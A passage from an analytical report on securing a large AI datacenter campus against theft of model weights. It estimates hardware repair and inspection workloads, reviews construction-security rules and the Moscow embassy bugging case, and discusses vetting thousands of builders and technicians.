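Established operators already pay for fences, guards and controlled doors. Microsoft says its data centers have steel and concrete fences, cameras and trained guards at the entrance, and that visits need advance approval. Inside, people identify themselves with two factors, one of them biometric, and may enter only the areas they are approved for. They pass through a metal detector when entering and leaving the server floor, and cameras cover the front and back of every rack. Google describes similar layers and states that fewer than 1% of its employees will ever set foot in one of its data centers. These are the companies' own accounts, and a newer developer's hastily built campus may not match them. For an established operator, the main additions at SL5 would be armed guards, the ban on working alone, shielded construction, government-style vetting and frequent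 inspection of devices.

### Secure government sites

A typical SCIF is a room or suite of offices of a few hundred to a few thousand square feet. The reference campus has as much floor space as a thousand 3,000-square-foot SCIFs.

The US government has also built much larger secure sites. The headquarters of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency in Virginia, which analyzes satellite imagery, has about 2.3 million square feet for some 8,500 people. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, has a main site of about one square mile (640 acres). So both the floor area and the fence of the reference campus would have precedents.

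The reference campus would hold far more computing than existing secure government sites for which figures are public. The National Security Agency's Utah Data Center, one of the largest of these, covers a million square feet or more, but only about 100,000 square feet of that is server halls. It was designed for about 65 megawatts, and the reference campus would draw 15 times as much for its computing equipment alone. El Capitan, Livermore's supercomputer for classified nuclear weapons work, has about 44,500 accelerators and draws about 30 megawatts. The reference campus would have 11 times as many accelerators and draw 33 times as much power.

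## How often must people touch the machines?

The more often people have to enter a hall and open a rack, the more escorts, door checks, tool searches and two-person work a campus needs. On a campus with half a million accelerators, something probably fails every few minutes. The best public evidence on failure rates comes from companies that counted interruptions while training a model on a large cluster. During training the accelerators work in lockstep, so a single fault can stop all of them, and the operator notices at once.

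### Failure rates

The best-known record is Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which covers 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The job stopped 466 times in that period. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for work such as firmware upgrades. It attributed about 78% of the 419 unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty GPUs caused 148 stops, GPU memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35.

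Failure rates varied widely in Meta's research clusters, which run many smaller jobs. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, followed two of them for 11 months. The larger cluster had almost three times as many failures per server as the smaller one, and technicians replaced its GPUs about three times as often, possibly because its workload was heavier. The larger cluster's failure rate also ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 servers per day over that period, affected by a driver bug, a new health check and a few bad network links. A repair crew sized for an average week would have been far too small in the worst weeks.

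*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports on a more recent Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs. GPU memory caused the most interruptions (23%), followed by devices on the servers' internal PCIe connections (18%).

There is much less public data on newer hardware. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by Lablup, a company that makes software for managing AI clusters, reports 17 failures in 55 days among 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs, which are a generation newer than the H100. With so few failures, the true rate could easily be 40% lower or 60% higher.

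| Cluster | Accelerators | Failures per 1,000 accelerators per day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 training, 2024 | 16,384 | 0.47 |
| Meta's larger research cluster | 16,000 | 0.81 |
| Meta's smaller research cluster | 8,000 | 0.29 |
| Meta's later training job | 32,000 | 0.29 |
| Lablup's B200 cluster, 2025 | 504 | 0.61 |

The table converts rates per server to rates per accelerator by assuming eight accelerators in each server. Salpekar and colleagues also estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes, or 0.8 per 1,000 accelerators per day. This is nearly three times the rate of their smaller job.

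None of these clusters used liquid-cooled racks of 72 accelerators like those on the reference campus. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that the copper backplane connecting the GPUs in such racks was still unreliable after extensive testing, and that the tools for diagnosing it were immature. Nobody had done a large training run on these racks at that point. Operators have since put hundreds of thousands of these chips to work, so the early problems can't have made them unusable, but operators haven't published comparable failure counts. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), most faults in the links between GPUs came from failed switch chips.

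Newer chips may fail more often because they have more memory and more connections. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from faults, cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older A100s. But newer chips are also better at containing such errors and can switch to spare rows of memory, and *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) found that these features reduced interruptions.

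### Which faults need a visit?

Operators can clear many faults remotely through software. The mildest need only a restart of the program, while others need a reset of the GPU or a reboot of the whole server. People have to enter the hall when a cable needs reseating, a coolant connection leaks or a part needs replacing.

The label "hardware fault" can be misleading, because some of these faults can be fixed without a technician. Ten of the 17 failures in Lablup's records produced one of Nvidia's numbered error codes. Nvidia's standard response was a program restart or automatic correction for two, a GPU reset for six and a server reboot for two. None of these ten needs a technician unless the fault comes back.

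Published estimates of the share of faults that a restart can fix differ widely. *Leto* cites 22.7% for 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and 73% for a study of 256 GPUs. A remote reset would fix some of the remaining faults, so not all of them need a visit. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) attributes 41% of the maintenance tickets in another ByteDance dataset to hardware, 13% to power, cooling and other facility problems, and 46% to software.

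Companies also publish figures for automation, which usually describe how the training job recovered rather than how often people repaired the hardware. Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days of Llama 3 training. Software moved the work to healthy machines, but somebody may still have had to repair the faulty ones later. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that the share of hardware failures resolved without people rose from 43% to 98% in five months, but this is also weak evidence of how many parts technicians had to replace.

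Counting interruptions can overstate the number of repairs, because one bad machine may stop a job many times. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. At Lablup, three of 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job.

### Visits at the reference campus

The number of physical interventions is the product of three quantities:

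**interventions per day = accelerators × failures per accelerator per day × share needing a visit**

A campus with 500,000 accelerators would have 250 failures a day, at a middle estimate of 0.5 failures per 1,000 accelerators per day. If 40% of those failures need a visit, roughly the hardware share of ByteDance's tickets, technicians would make 100 visits a day.

The low case assumes that 20% of faults need a visit. This matches an illustrative input in *AIReSim*, a simulator of cluster repairs, where 80% of faults go no further than automated repair (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026). The high case assumes 75%, close to the share of ByteDance's training failures that a restart did not fix.

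To estimate staffing from the number of visits, suppose each visit takes two technicians two hours, including door checks, the repair, a test and paperwork. A pair can then make three visits in a shift. If each person works 220 shifts a year, the company must employ about 1.7 people for every position it fills daily.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 1,000 accelerators per day | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
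| Failures per day on the campus | 150 | 250 | 400 |
| Share needing a visit | 20% | 40% | 75% |
| Visits per day | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| Technician pairs working each day | 10 | 33 | 100 |
| Technicians employed | 33 | 110 | 330 |

Two rough checks support the middle case. If Meta had replaced a GPU after every stop caused by a faulty GPU or its memory, the same replacement rate would mean 124 replacements a day at the reference campus. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month. If those rates are per server, with eight accelerators in each, the campus would have about 40 to 100 hardware failures a day.

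The two-person rule accounts for at most half of these technicians, or 55 people in the middle case. It probably accounts for fewer, because a tray full of accelerators often takes two people to lift anyway. A campus with about 500 permanent staff can manage this addition if the company can find enough people who pass the vetting.

The calculation leaves out parts that fail without stopping a job, such as a redundant fan or power supply, and most visits to cooling and power equipment. AMD's *Data Center Design Guide* calls for regular predictive maintenance of the highest-power racks by technicians trained in both high voltage and liquid cooling.

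Failed network links could add anywhere from about ten visits a day to hundreds. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a failure rate of 0.057% a month for the links between servers and switches at Alibaba. With one link per accelerator, that would mean about ten failures a day. *MCCL* (2026) gives a much more pessimistic example in which links last five years on average, which would mean about 270 failures a day.

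Machines may need the most repairs in their first months. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose daily hardware failure rate started at 2% and eventually fell to 0.1%. A campus that opens one building after another will have new machines throughout construction, so its busiest time for repairs will come while thousands of builders are still on the site.

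### The cost of looking at everything

Inspection could take more labor than repair. Suppose RAND's weekly device inspection covers the whole campus and a pair needs half an hour per rack:

7,000 racks × 0.5 hours × 2 people = 7,000 person-hours a week

That is full-time work for 175 people at 40 hours a week, before leave. Repairs in the middle case take 2,800 person-hours a week.

Half an hour per rack is also optimistic. A rack like the GB300 NVL72 has 18 trays of accelerators, nine trays of switches and, according to Lenovo, six or eight power shelves. The inspectors would have less than a minute for each, enough to notice a strange cable but not to find a device inside a tray. Opening all 27 trays in every rack and spending 20 minutes on each would take 126,000 person-hours a week, the work of more than 3,000 full-time inspectors. Each rack would also be out of service for nine hours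 a week, which would reduce the campus's computing capacity by 5%.

Frequent inspection also creates a security risk. Weekly checks would put people at a rack 364,000 times a year, ten times as often as repairs would in the middle case. Each check gives a bribed inspector another opportunity, though the second person makes it harder to use.

The company could inspect a random tenth of the racks each week, which would take 700 person-hours. A planted device would have a 10% chance of being in any one week's sample and a 65% chance of being in at least one sample within ten weeks. This is a reasonable way to deter someone who wants to tamper with many racks. It is a poor defense against a single device that needs only a day to copy the weights, but so is inspecting every rack weekly, which would find the device after three and a half days on average.

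Numbered seals on the doors and trays would let inspectors check a rack much faster. At two minutes per rack, pairs of inspectors could check every seal in about 470 person-hours a week. Each rack would also need a full inspection after a repair, preferably by a different pair from the one that did the work, which adds 700 person-hours in the middle case. The total is about 1,200 person-hours a week, a sixth of the original total. However, a skilled attacker may be able to copy a seal, and seals don't protect against components altered before delivery.

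Door switches, cameras and software that detects unfamiliar hardware could raise an alarm in seconds instead of days. If they flagged 1% of racks each week, inspecting those racks would take only 70 person-hours, plus the 700 for racks that technicians had just repaired. Robots could carry some of the sensors, and Fortune (2026) reports that AI companies are already buying robot dogs for patrols and video surveillance. But the company must also protect the sensors and their software against the same attackers, and a passive recorder clipped to a cable may not trigger any of them.

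The best arrangement probably combines sensors and seals on every rack, a full check after each repair, and random inspections that include opening some trays. This differs from RAND's example of looking at everything weekly, but it might well catch more.

### What happens to a failed part?

A repair brings people, tools and parts across the security boundary, and some of these crossings are easy to overlook. A typical repair might go like this:

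1. **Alarm.** Software notices the fault. In Meta's research clusters, it checks each server every five minutes. A serious fault removes the server from use immediately, while a minor one waits until the current job ends. Nothing crosses the boundary.
2. **Remote repair.** Software restarts or resets the machine and runs tests. If the supplier's engineers log in from outside to help, they cross the boundary without entering the building.
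3. **Entry.** If the remote repair fails, two technicians go in. Fluidstack's *L1 Data Center Technician*, a cloud company's job advertisement, lists typical tasks: reseating and swapping cables, exchanging server trays and replacing hardware. An **outsider** crosses the boundary if the job needs the supplier's own specialist, and that person needs an escort.
4. **Diagnosis.** The technicians may need a test instrument, a laptop or equipment for draining coolant. Each **tool** that crosses could carry a recorder in or data out. The company can avoid most of these crossings by keeping a set of tools inside permanently.
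5. **Replacement.** A new part enters. If the company keeps a stock inside the boundary, it can inspect and X-ray the parts before anyone needs them urgently.
6. **Removal.** The failed part comes out of the rack. An accelerator's memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but drives and firmware chips keep theirs, and one tray can contain all three. The technicians should remove the drives before the tray goes anywhere else.
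7. **Return or disposal.** The supplier may want the part back for repair or to honor the warranty. A **part that held data** then leaves the site, and a repaired one may come back with unwelcome changes. If nobody can repair it, the company should destroy the drives and firmware chips on site before a recycler takes the rest.

The company could destroy every failed tray, but that would be expensive. Patel and Nishball put the price of a GB200 rack at $3.1 million in 2025, or well over $100,000 for each of its 18 accelerator trays.

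Better designs can shorten the time people spend at the rack. The trays in Nvidia's next generation have no internal cables (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin*), so technicians have fewer connections to disturb.

### Leaving failed units in place

The easiest way to avoid a visit is to leave a broken machine unrepaired. This works fairly well for network links. When Nvidia's engineers disabled 10% of the links between switches in a 60-server test, the slowest connections lost a similar share of their bandwidth (11%), according to *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026).

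Accelerators are harder to leave unrepaired because a large training job splits the model across tightly connected groups of them, and one failure can stop a whole group. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) studied a job on about 32,000 GPUs in groups of 64. If 0.1% of the GPUs fail, the 33 or so failures are usually in different groups. Those groups contain about 2,100 GPUs, so the job loses 6% of its capacity.

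At the middle rate of 100 visits a day, the reference campus would have 0.1% of its accelerators out of service after five days without repairs. After a year without repairs, it would have lost about 7% of its capacity even if each fault disabled only one accelerator, and about 25% if each fault disabled all four in a tray. Leaving failed hardware in place until the next generation of chips arrives is therefore unrealistic at this failure rate.

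Arfeen and colleagues propose software that lets a group continue with fewer GPUs. In their simulations, this cuts the loss to about 3% even with many failures. A redesigned rack that gives the surviving GPUs extra power would bring it below 1%. They built a prototype of the software, but the rack is only a proposal. The method could help security by making repairs less urgent.

Hardware failures should disrupt running finished models less than training them. If each copy of a model runs on ten accelerators, one failed accelerator stops only that copy, and thousands of others keep running.

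### Spare machines and batched repairs

Operators already keep spare machines so that a job can continue while a broken one waits for repair. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers for the 60 used in training, and *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run with four for 60. Simulations by Pattabiraman and colleagues suggest that a much larger job could manage with a smaller share of spares, about 1.6%, though the repair times and failure rates they used are illustrative. For jobs with groups of 64 GPUs, Arfeen and colleagues calculate that an operator would need 7.6% spares without their software.

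If the reference campus kept 5% of its racks in reserve, it would have 350 spare racks with 25,000 accelerators, which could use 50 megawatts. Spares let the company choose when to repair faults, but they don't reduce the number of faults.

It could then batch the repairs. If each of the six buildings had one repair day a week, about 117 faults would be waiting in each building in the middle case, enough work for 39 pairs of technicians. The total labor would hardly change, because 700 faults spread at random over 7,000 racks would still affect more than 650 racks. But each hall could be locked and empty six days out of seven, apart from emergencies and inspections. Motion detectors would become much more useful, and the supplier's technicians could come on scheduled days with escorts ready.

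The capacity lost while faults await repair depends on how much each fault disables. If each fault takes a whole rack out of service, an average of about 350 racks, or 5% of capacity, would be waiting for repair. If each disables only one tray, the average loss is about 0.3%. Software that keeps a damaged rack working therefore matters far more than the exact repair schedule.

Meta lets a job finish before taking a server with a minor fault out of service, which is a mild form of batching. A weekly schedule for a whole AI campus appears to be only an idea so far. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) goes further and describes a concept for a site that tolerates delays and has minimal staff, which would suit some uses of AI better than others.

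### Robots

Meta has made the most publicly known progress on repair robots, but the ones in regular use do simple jobs. *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres* (Sheera, 2026) reports that Meta's tugger robots already move heavy racks. Meta has also deployed a robotic finger that presses power buttons, according to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*.

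The more useful robots are still in trials. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) lists swapping network cables, restarting servers and reseating hardware among their tasks. A pair of two-armed robots has been practicing cabling at Meta's campus in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025, according to tbreak. Meta's test robots are slower than technicians and have trouble with cables on the floor. People may also have to let them through doors and lead them between buildings. One worker estimated that a robot that swapped cables well might take over as much as 80% of some workloads. Even if robots took over 80% of all repairs, the reference campus would still need 20 human visits a day in the middle case. Meta says its expansion requires more skilled workers, Techstrong.it reports.

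Microsoft Research is developing robots that handle optical transceivers, the small plug-in modules that connect fiber cables to equipment. In April 2025, Datatechvibe's *Microsoft Research Details Early-Stage Modular Robotics For Data Centres* described two of the robots as prototypes. No public figures show how much computing capacity an operator would lose by relying on such robots, though slower repairs would leave more equipment waiting to be fixed.

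Robots also create security problems. They have cameras, software and motors, and often a wireless connection, which the draft SL5 rules forbid in a Red Zone. Someone also has to repair the robots. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a design study for data centers in space, would normally use robots for repairs but still calls for repair facilities and technical personnel at gigawatt scale.

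For a campus on the ground, robots will probably be most useful for a few frequent, standardized jobs, such as reseating a cable. If the company designs its racks and halls so that robots can do those jobs, it may keep people away from many machines without a robot that can do everything a technician can.

### A repair shop inside the fence

A company can also keep failed parts on the site by repairing them there. Its technicians would replace a broken tray with one from stock and take the broken one to a workshop within the security boundary. There, vetted staff would replace the faulty component, test the tray and return it to stock. Technicians would visit the racks just as often, but far fewer parts and outside specialists would cross the boundary.

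The obstacle is that suppliers hold most of the necessary skills, diagnostic software and components. Kokolis and colleagues define permanent hardware faults as ones that need repair or replacement by a vendor, and many of IBM's failures also needed vendor repair. A company would have to negotiate for the supplier to train the workshop's staff or station vetted supplier employees there. There is no good public evidence on how much this would slow repairs. But with enough spare trays, the machines could return to service once the faulty trays were swapped, however long the workshop took to repair them.

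## Can thousands of construction workers and technicians be vetted or supervised?

The reference campus would have about 500 permanent staff, including repair technicians, and a company can screen that many people before it opens the halls. The 7,000 construction workers are a harder problem because they come and go, and they build parts of the site that are hidden once it is finished.

Once a crew has closed a wall, filled a cable trench or poured a floor, a guard can't see what is inside. A hidden device could stay for as long as the building stands. It would need power and would have trouble sending out terabytes of weights unnoticed. But a sensor on a power line might only need to capture a 32-byte encryption key, and a remote switch hidden in a circuit breaker could shut down a hall without sending any data.

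### The US embassy in Moscow

The best-known case of a building bugged during construction is the US embassy in Moscow. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on terms for building new embassies in each other's capitals. According to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *About the Embassy*, the host country would do the site work, foundations and structure with its own materials, and its workers would install most of the other systems under the owner's supervision. The Americans kept only the interior finishing of the top four floors.

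Work on the eight-story office building at the U.S. embassy in Moscow began in 1979. According to a statement in the Congressional Record (1990), the first evidence of bugging emerged in 1980 and was confirmed in 1982 and 1983, but construction went on until August 1985, when the United States locked the Soviet workers out. *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990), a fact sheet from GAO, Congress's audit office, reports that inspectors then found the building, which was about 65% complete, "permeated" with eavesdropping devices.

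TIME reported that the building had cost $22 million. The Los Angeles Times (1987) gave a preliminary estimate of about $90 million for removing the devices and meeting security standards. By 1990 the State Department wanted $270 million, mostly for security, to demolish everything above the basement and rebuild. The alternatives GAO examined ranged from $222 million to $336 million. Congress did not fund the plan that year. Henry Hyde (1990), the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, blamed the delay partly on the options, which he called "universally unsavory".

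Congress eventually appropriated $240 million, about eleven times the original cost without adjusting for inflation. In 1992 Russia agreed to let Americans build with American materials. Architects and builders with top-secret clearances took the building down to the sixth-floor slab, then added four new floors and a penthouse. The State Department approved the building for use in May 2000, nearly 15 years after the lockout.

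According to *Cleaning the Bug House* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Americans went ahead with this even though the Soviet security chief, Vadim Bakatin, had given their ambassador the plans for the bugging. They presumably couldn't be sure the plans were complete.

An AI company in Texas is in a much better position because it chooses its own builders and suppliers. An attacker would have to recruit someone on the crew, get an agent hired or tamper with equipment before delivery. But if the company found devices in the structure of a running hall with billions of dollars of chips inside, it would face much the same choice as the State Department.

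### The rules for building a SCIF

The US government addresses this problem in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), which implements ICD 705. The 2021 version was still in force after a policy change in May 2026, according to the property firm Cushman & Wakefield.

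Before a construction contract is awarded, a site security manager writes a construction security plan, and the official who will later accredit the SCIF approves it. The plan covers matters such as who may enter, what guards search and how contractors handle the drawings. The manager inspects the site periodically and must report any violation to the accrediting official within three business days.

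The next step is to decide who may do which work. Abroad, the rules allow only Americans with security clearances to do finishing work, as opposed to general construction. Finishing work includes closing up walls, sealing wallboard, fitting trim and painting. This makes sense because the finishing crew is the last to see inside the walls.

Construction surveillance technicians hold top-secret clearances and watch the workers who have none. They know the building trades well enough to recognize work that looks wrong. At a new site abroad, uncleared workers may install the main utility lines if technicians monitor the workers. Someone must observe the places where lines enter the perimeter and watch any trench being filled.

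Materials get similar treatment. If staff can't inspect an item properly, they can have it shipped securely from the United States, or have cleared buyers pick one at random from a local supplier's shelf without revealing what it is for. The item then travels under a courier's constant watch or in a tamper-evident container, and is kept in a locked store. If the courier loses sight of it, staff may not use it in the SCIF.

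At the end, specialists may search the building for surveillance devices before the official accredits it. Many of these rules are mandatory only outside the United States:

| Step | Inside the United States | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Security plan and site security manager | Required | Required |
| General construction | US citizens preferred, permanent residents and some others allowed with safeguards | US citizens and firms, with exceptions on military sites |
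| Finishing work | No general clearance rule | Secret or top-secret clearance, depending on the threat |
| Surveillance technicians | If the accrediting official requires them | Generally required, unless the builders have top-secret clearances |
| Site guards | Optional | Required |
| Construction materials | No special rules for buying, shipping and storage | Controlled purchase, shipping and storage |
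| Search for devices in a new building | Not automatic | Required where the threat is highest, optional elsewhere |

A campus in Texas that copied ICD 705 would therefore get the lighter rules. These seem reasonable for a few rooms in an ordinary American office building, but weak for a site that a foreign state may treat as a top priority for years. The draft SL5 standard doesn't specify whether to use the domestic or overseas construction rules. It's also unclear whether its own entry rules would cover an empty hall, which holds no protected information and so may not count as a Red Zone yet. A company facing the most capable states should probably adopt the overseas rules for finishing work and materials, wherever the campus is.

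### How many people would that involve?

The peak workforce understates the number of people to vet, because workers leave and others replace them. No operator publishes turnover figures for these sites, but the total amount of work gives a rough idea. Gizmodo quotes an estimate for Microsoft's new data centers in Texas of 11.8 million work hours and 2,892 jobs at the peak. With the same ratio, the reference campus would need:

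- 11.8 million hours ÷ 2,892 jobs ≈ 4,080 hours per peak job
- 7,000 jobs × 4,080 hours ≈ 28.6 million hours, or 14,300 years of full-time work

If the average worker stays a year, 14,300 different people will work on the site. If the average stay is six months, twice as many will.

Most of these workers and technicians will never need to enter a finished data hall. Crews that level the ground, pave roads or build the substation can work outside the future Red Zones, where electricians, pipefitters and cable installers will spend a lot of time. The shares in the table, the lengths of stay and the numbers of workers that one person can watch are all assumptions. Under the overseas SCIF rules, the site security manager sets the ratio of escorts to workers.

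| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stay | 18 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Different people over the whole project | 9,500 | 14,300 | 28,600 |
| Share working in future Red Zones | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| People to vet for those areas | 950 | 4,300 | 14,300 |
| Workers in those areas at the peak | 700 | 2,100 | 3,500 |
| Workers per supervisor | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Supervisors at the peak | 70 | 420 | 1,170 |

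These supervisors would watch for tampering and would be additional to the foremen who run the work. In the middle case the company would need 420 of them, almost as many as its permanent staff. If they had to meet the standard for construction surveillance technicians, each would need both a top-secret clearance and a good knowledge of building work, a combination few people have.

A company may also struggle to find out who is on its site. Searchlight New Mexico reports that Oracle counted 2,105 construction workers at Project Jupiter, a data center site in New Mexico, at the end of June 2026, but about 1,600 records couldn't be matched to a ZIP code. Oracle said the data came from voluntary self-reporting. These were counts of local jobs, not security records, and the contractors may well know more, but a security manager would need a verified name and address for everyone.

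Subcontracting makes workers harder to vet and supervise. A lawyer at the Workers Defense Project, a Texas labor group, told TIME (2026) that an "expansive web of contractors and subcontractors" under time pressure leads to safety violations at sites like Stargate, though he had not visited one. Contractors who neglect safety rules may also neglect badge checks. Oracle (2026) describes regular outside audits, daily task planning and open reporting channels at Abilene. A security manager could build on these routines, but safety auditors don't look for workers employed by a foreign intelligence service.

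The main electrical and mechanical contractors at Abilene report directly to the owner instead of working under a general contractor, according to Construction Digest. The owner can therefore write security rules into each firm's contract and require the firm to impose them on its subcontractors, as Thiergart and colleagues recommend for suppliers. The same article mentions workers from 37 states, so investigators would have to check records and references across much of the country.

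### How long do clearances take?

US government vetting has become much faster. The number of open cases at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most background investigations, fell from 259,000 to 101,000 in about a year and a half. It then rose to 121,000 in the April to June 2026 quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

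In that quarter, an investigation for the high-risk tier, which includes top-secret jobs, took 82 days on average. The whole process, from start to decision, took a projected 146 days for the fastest 90% of cases, against a target of 75 days. A preliminary decision, which lets someone start work while the full check continues, took 24 days.

The volume of vetting looks manageable for one campus. If a company submitted all 4,300 people in the middle case at once, it would add less than 4% to DCSA's open cases. Ten campuses doing this at the same time would add 36%, which would probably slow processing for all applicants.

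Time is a bigger problem, because a worker who stays for six months would spend nearly five of them waiting for a full vetting decision. The company could start vetting earlier, since the work inside the halls comes late. Epoch AI reports that crews at Abilene began clearing land in May 2024 and Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025. Twelve months is enough to vet a finishing crew if the contractor can name its members that far ahead and keep them.

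AI might shorten the wait for clearances. DCSA is trying to let AI make many small decisions and pass the results to a human, according to *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). But the official averages for that same quarter were still several months, so the speedup can't yet apply to most cases from start to finish.

Faster checks also don't help if nobody enforces the results. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* that auditors found the Transportation Security Administration had failed to enforce its own screening rules at about 20 airports. Some workers kept active badges for months despite security notices that should have disqualified them. Like a construction site, an airport has many employers whose staff need badges quickly. A campus would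 need a badge system that automatically blocks entry until a worker's check is complete, and blocks it again as soon as the approval lapses.

### Government or private vetting?

The government grants security clearances to people who need access to classified information, usually through an agency or a contractor with classified work. A commercial data center normally has no such work, so an AI company can't just buy clearances for its builders. It must vet them itself or make a new arrangement with the government.

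Thiergart and colleagues describe their private tiers as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but call private vetting "inherently limited". A private investigator can check court records, former employers and references, but can't search intelligence files to see whether an applicant's business partner works for a foreign service. Thiergart and colleagues suggest classified contracts as one way to involve the government. The SL5 Task Force has since added that the private scheme would "benefit greatly" from government information-sharing even if the government doesn't do the vetting.

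In her 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that clearances are too slow for the AI industry and that companies don't have time to switch to an all-citizen workforce. She said that a very high proportion of their technical staff are not US citizens, possibly including irreplaceable people in critical positions. She wanted new vetting systems open to anyone who wants to work for the American side and can pass. Her figures were informal, based on her contacts with the companies.

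Her argument about speed is weaker now, because the full process for high-risk jobs takes about 146 days, down from about 200 when she spoke. Her point about citizenship still holds for researchers, because a company can't easily replace a leading one. It matters less for the people who build and repair the halls, because the company can give a cable installer who lacks the right approval a job on another part of the site.

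The best way to vet builders may be to divide the checks between the company and the government. The company would check identity, employment and criminal records for everyone, and the government would search its own files for the few thousand who enter areas that will become Red Zones. This would take much less government labor than full clearances. It would not catch everyone, but neither do full clearances. Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI both held them while they spied for Moscow.

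Private vetting also has legal limits:

- **Background reports.** Federal law requires an employer to tell applicants about a report from an outside screening firm, get their consent and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. California's ICRAA adds further rules for investigations into a person's character.
- **Lie detectors.** Federal law bars most private employers from using them to screen applicants, with narrow exceptions.
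- **Citizenship.** A private employer generally can't reserve jobs for US citizens unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A company that copied ICD 705's preference for citizens on its own initiative could break the law.
- **Monitoring.** California's CPRA gives workers rights over the data an employer collects about them. Illinois's BIPA requires written consent before a company takes fingerprints or face scans, which many door systems use.

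The SL5 Task Force lists monitoring in California and Illinois as an open question, along with how to screen non-citizens to an equivalent standard. A company can avoid some state laws by building elsewhere, but the federal rules apply everywhere. A formal government partnership could solve the problem of requiring citizenship, because the requirement would then come from a contract or regulation.

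### Finished halls beside unfinished ones

Vetting is harder because AI companies bring models onto a campus before the builders have left. At Abilene, construction overlapped with running machines for about 13 months.

ICD 705 addresses a similar problem on a smaller scale by requiring barriers that separate workers renovating a SCIF from its operations and block their view. On a campus, the equivalent is a fence around each finished building, with its own gate and road. A building on the reference campus has about 500,000 square feet of floor. If it is square and has one story, a fence 50 meters from its walls would be about 1.3 kilometers long. Such a fence is cheap for a site like this, and it makes a builder who wanders toward an operating data hall easy to spot.

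A fence can't separate systems that the buildings share. An electrician who connects a new hall to the campus power loop may be working on equipment that also feeds one already in use. The Abilene buildings run on a single integrated network, according to TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*, so each new building needs cables into the running part. The company could have the vetted crew make these connections at scheduled times. It could also give each building its own power and cooling, at a higher cost.

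Prefabricated modules would reduce the number of people on site. A factory can assemble a power room or cooling unit with a smaller and more stable workforce, and inspectors can examine it before it leaves. But the company then has to trust the factory. The Soviets made concrete parts for the Moscow embassy away from the site, where the Americans couldn't watch. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that manufacturers' claims to build modules to SCIF standards "may not be accurate", and it applies the same security standards wherever construction happens.

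A finished module is also harder to inspect than its parts, because it arrives packed with cables and sealed equipment. Inspectors would need to check it before the factory closes the panels, then seal it for the journey. The company could also order identical modules for sensitive and ordinary buildings and assign them at random on arrival. An attacker would then have to tamper with many modules to be confident of reaching a Red Zone, which would increase the risk of discovery.

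Having a small vetted crew do the final fitting-out would reduce the vetting problem the most. Ordinary contractors would build the shell, install the heavy equipment and leave. Specialists would then search the empty hall, and after that only the vetted crew would close the remaining walls, install the network cables and bring in the racks. If this final stage takes 5% to 10% of all work hours, the company would need about 290 to 570 vetted people over two and a half years, compared with 2,100 workers at the peak in the middle case. The crew could move from one building to the next, which would give the company a reason to keep them, and they would need vetting only once before starting.

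This approach could delay the opening, because trades that now work side by side would have to work one after another. Whatever earlier workers had put into the concrete, ducts and heavy equipment would also still be there when the vetted crew took over. Surveillance technicians could concentrate on work that is about to be permanently covered, photographing everything before workers pour a floor or fill a trench. Architects can reduce how much gets covered by running cables and pipes along the surface of walls, where an inspector can still reach them years later.

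## Can protection be confined to the parts that hold the weights?

A company could avoid much of this work by applying the strictest rules only to a small enclave and running the rest of the campus like an ordinary data center. Most builders, chiller mechanics and repair technicians would not need top-level vetting, and far fewer walls would need shielding. But a campus exists to train and run models, and a model in use fills the memory of many accelerators, which makes it difficult to keep the weights within a small area.

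Encryption can't yet protect the weights while they are in use, because accelerators can't compute on encrypted numbers at a useful speed. In a 2025 paper on confidential inference, Anthropic judged the methods for this too immature for large AI models. The decrypted weights therefore stay in accelerator memory for as long as the service runs. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on disguising how GPUs lay out their memory, calls the weights an unusually stable target for this reason.

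The company also can't keep the weights in a few guarded racks and send them out as needed. According to VentureBeat, a GB300 accelerator reads its memory at about 8 terabytes a second, and it has to reread the weights constantly to produce an answer. Its network connection to other racks carries only about 0.1 terabytes a second, so an accelerator that fetched its weights from those racks would spend nearly all its time waiting.

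### How large would the enclave be?

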